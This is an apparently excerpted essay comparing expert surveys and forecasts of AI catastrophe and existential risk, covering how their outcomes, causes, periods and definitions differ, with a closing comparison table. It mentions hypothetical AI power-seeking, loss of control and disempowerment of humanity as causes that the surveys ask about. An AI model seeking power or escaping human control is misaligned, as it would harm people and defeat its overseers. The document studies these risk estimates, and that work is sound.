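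Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that it did not specify how AI would cause extinction. He called the scenarios vague in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, while Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. Because the survey did not specify a mechanism, nobody can tell how much of the 5% comes from misalignment, and two people can give the same answer without agreeing about indifferent developers.

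AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using responses from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. The median had doubled since 2023. A change in how researchers classify indifferent developers could not have caused this, because the question does not depend on that classification. The researchers may have become more worried, or a different mix of people may have replied. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented.

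Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the survey's lower quartile as 1% and its upper quartile as 25%, which is 25 times as high. The indifferent share, *s*, would have to be 0.96 to change an estimate by that much. For most plausible values of *s*, then, researchers disagree much more about how dangerous AI is than they would about how to classify the danger.

Attributing a difference between surveys to wording alone is risky. Before a public event at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question and got a mean of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely reasons besides wording for the difference from the 2023 survey. The audience had chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed.

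### Estimates that combine accidents and deliberate harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that defined an AI-related catastrophe by its death toll, as one that kills over 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

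These estimates are conditional on the speed of progress, not on the developers' attitude. Forecasters could answer a similar pair of questions, one assuming that developers would delay a dangerous release and one assuming that they would not. The difference between their answers would show how much they think carefulness matters, without requiring them to define "unintended".

The institute also asked about smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven one by 2050 at 62%. Forecasters most often expected such disasters to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by AI-assisted military systems. Some of these harms would be accidents and others deliberate, so the 62% is not the probability of misalignment under either the broad or the narrow definition.

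*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides AI risks by subject instead. Its 272 experts assessed 24 risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations took no additional measures. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explains that catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or less tangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. This definition is much wider than the one in AI Impacts' surveys.

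Adding these 18 probabilities would give at least 180%, but a probability can't exceed 100%. If each were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If all 18 risks always led to catastrophe together, it would be 10%. The true overlap is unknown, but a catastrophe after a release rushed to keep up with a rival could fall under several of the risks.

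The experts also considered a scenario in which organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophic harm fell, but stayed above 10% for five risks, including dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. This comparison is informative about indifference because it concerns what people would do about the danger. It does not give a value for *s*, though, because governments change their behaviour as well as developers.

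*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) separates the outcome from its cause. It gave AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models and then asked them to choose the most likely cause from four categories. Almost all chose loss of control. The answers are weak evidence about the real danger, because language models learn from what people have written about it. Asking about the outcome first is still sensible, because a disagreement about the cause leaves the probability of the outcome unchanged.

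However, we can't infer a cause's share of the total probability from the fact that someone chose it as the most likely. They could choose loss of control because they gave it 40% and every other cause 20%, or because they gave it 97%. To estimate *s*, researchers would need to ask each person for the total probability of alignment failure and then for the part involving indifferent developers. Among the published totals above, only the one comment in Bensinger's survey provides both figures.

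### Which totals can be compared

Two total probabilities are comparable if they are for the same outcome, cause, period and conditions. Answers to the general question in AI Impacts' two latest surveys are reasonably comparable, as are Carlsmith's original and revised totals. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios differ only in the condition the institute meant to vary.

Other comparisons are misleading. Carlsmith's original 5% matches the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but he counted only unintended power-seeking before 2070, while the survey's respondents could count any AI-caused catastrophe at any time. Bensinger's median of 30% is higher than both, even though his question leaves out deliberate harm. Misalignment catastrophes can't be more likely than all AI catastrophes combined, but Bensinger surveyed different people and asked about a drastic loss of future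 value, which includes more than extinction and disempowerment.

Subtracting one study's total from another's does not show how much of the risk comes from developers' indifference. If one group estimates a 10% chance of any AI catastrophe and another estimates a 5% chance of one caused by misalignment, the difference may only mean that the second group is less worried.

| Estimate | Outcome | Cause | Period | Central estimate | Affected by how one classifies indifferent developers? |
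|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, research question | Drastic loss of future value | Too little technical safety research | Any time | Median 20% | No, but it matters whether developers use the research |
| Bensinger, deployers' wishes question | Drastic loss of future value | AI systems not doing what deployers wanted or intended | Any time | Median 30% | Yes |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | Unintended power-seeking by AI | By 2070 | About 5%, later more than 10% | Yes |
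| AI Impacts, general question | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Future AI advances | Any time | Median 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI | By 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress | No |
| MIT | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or comparable harm | Each of 24 overlapping risks | 2025 to 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of the risks | Only when assigning a catastrophe to one of the risks |
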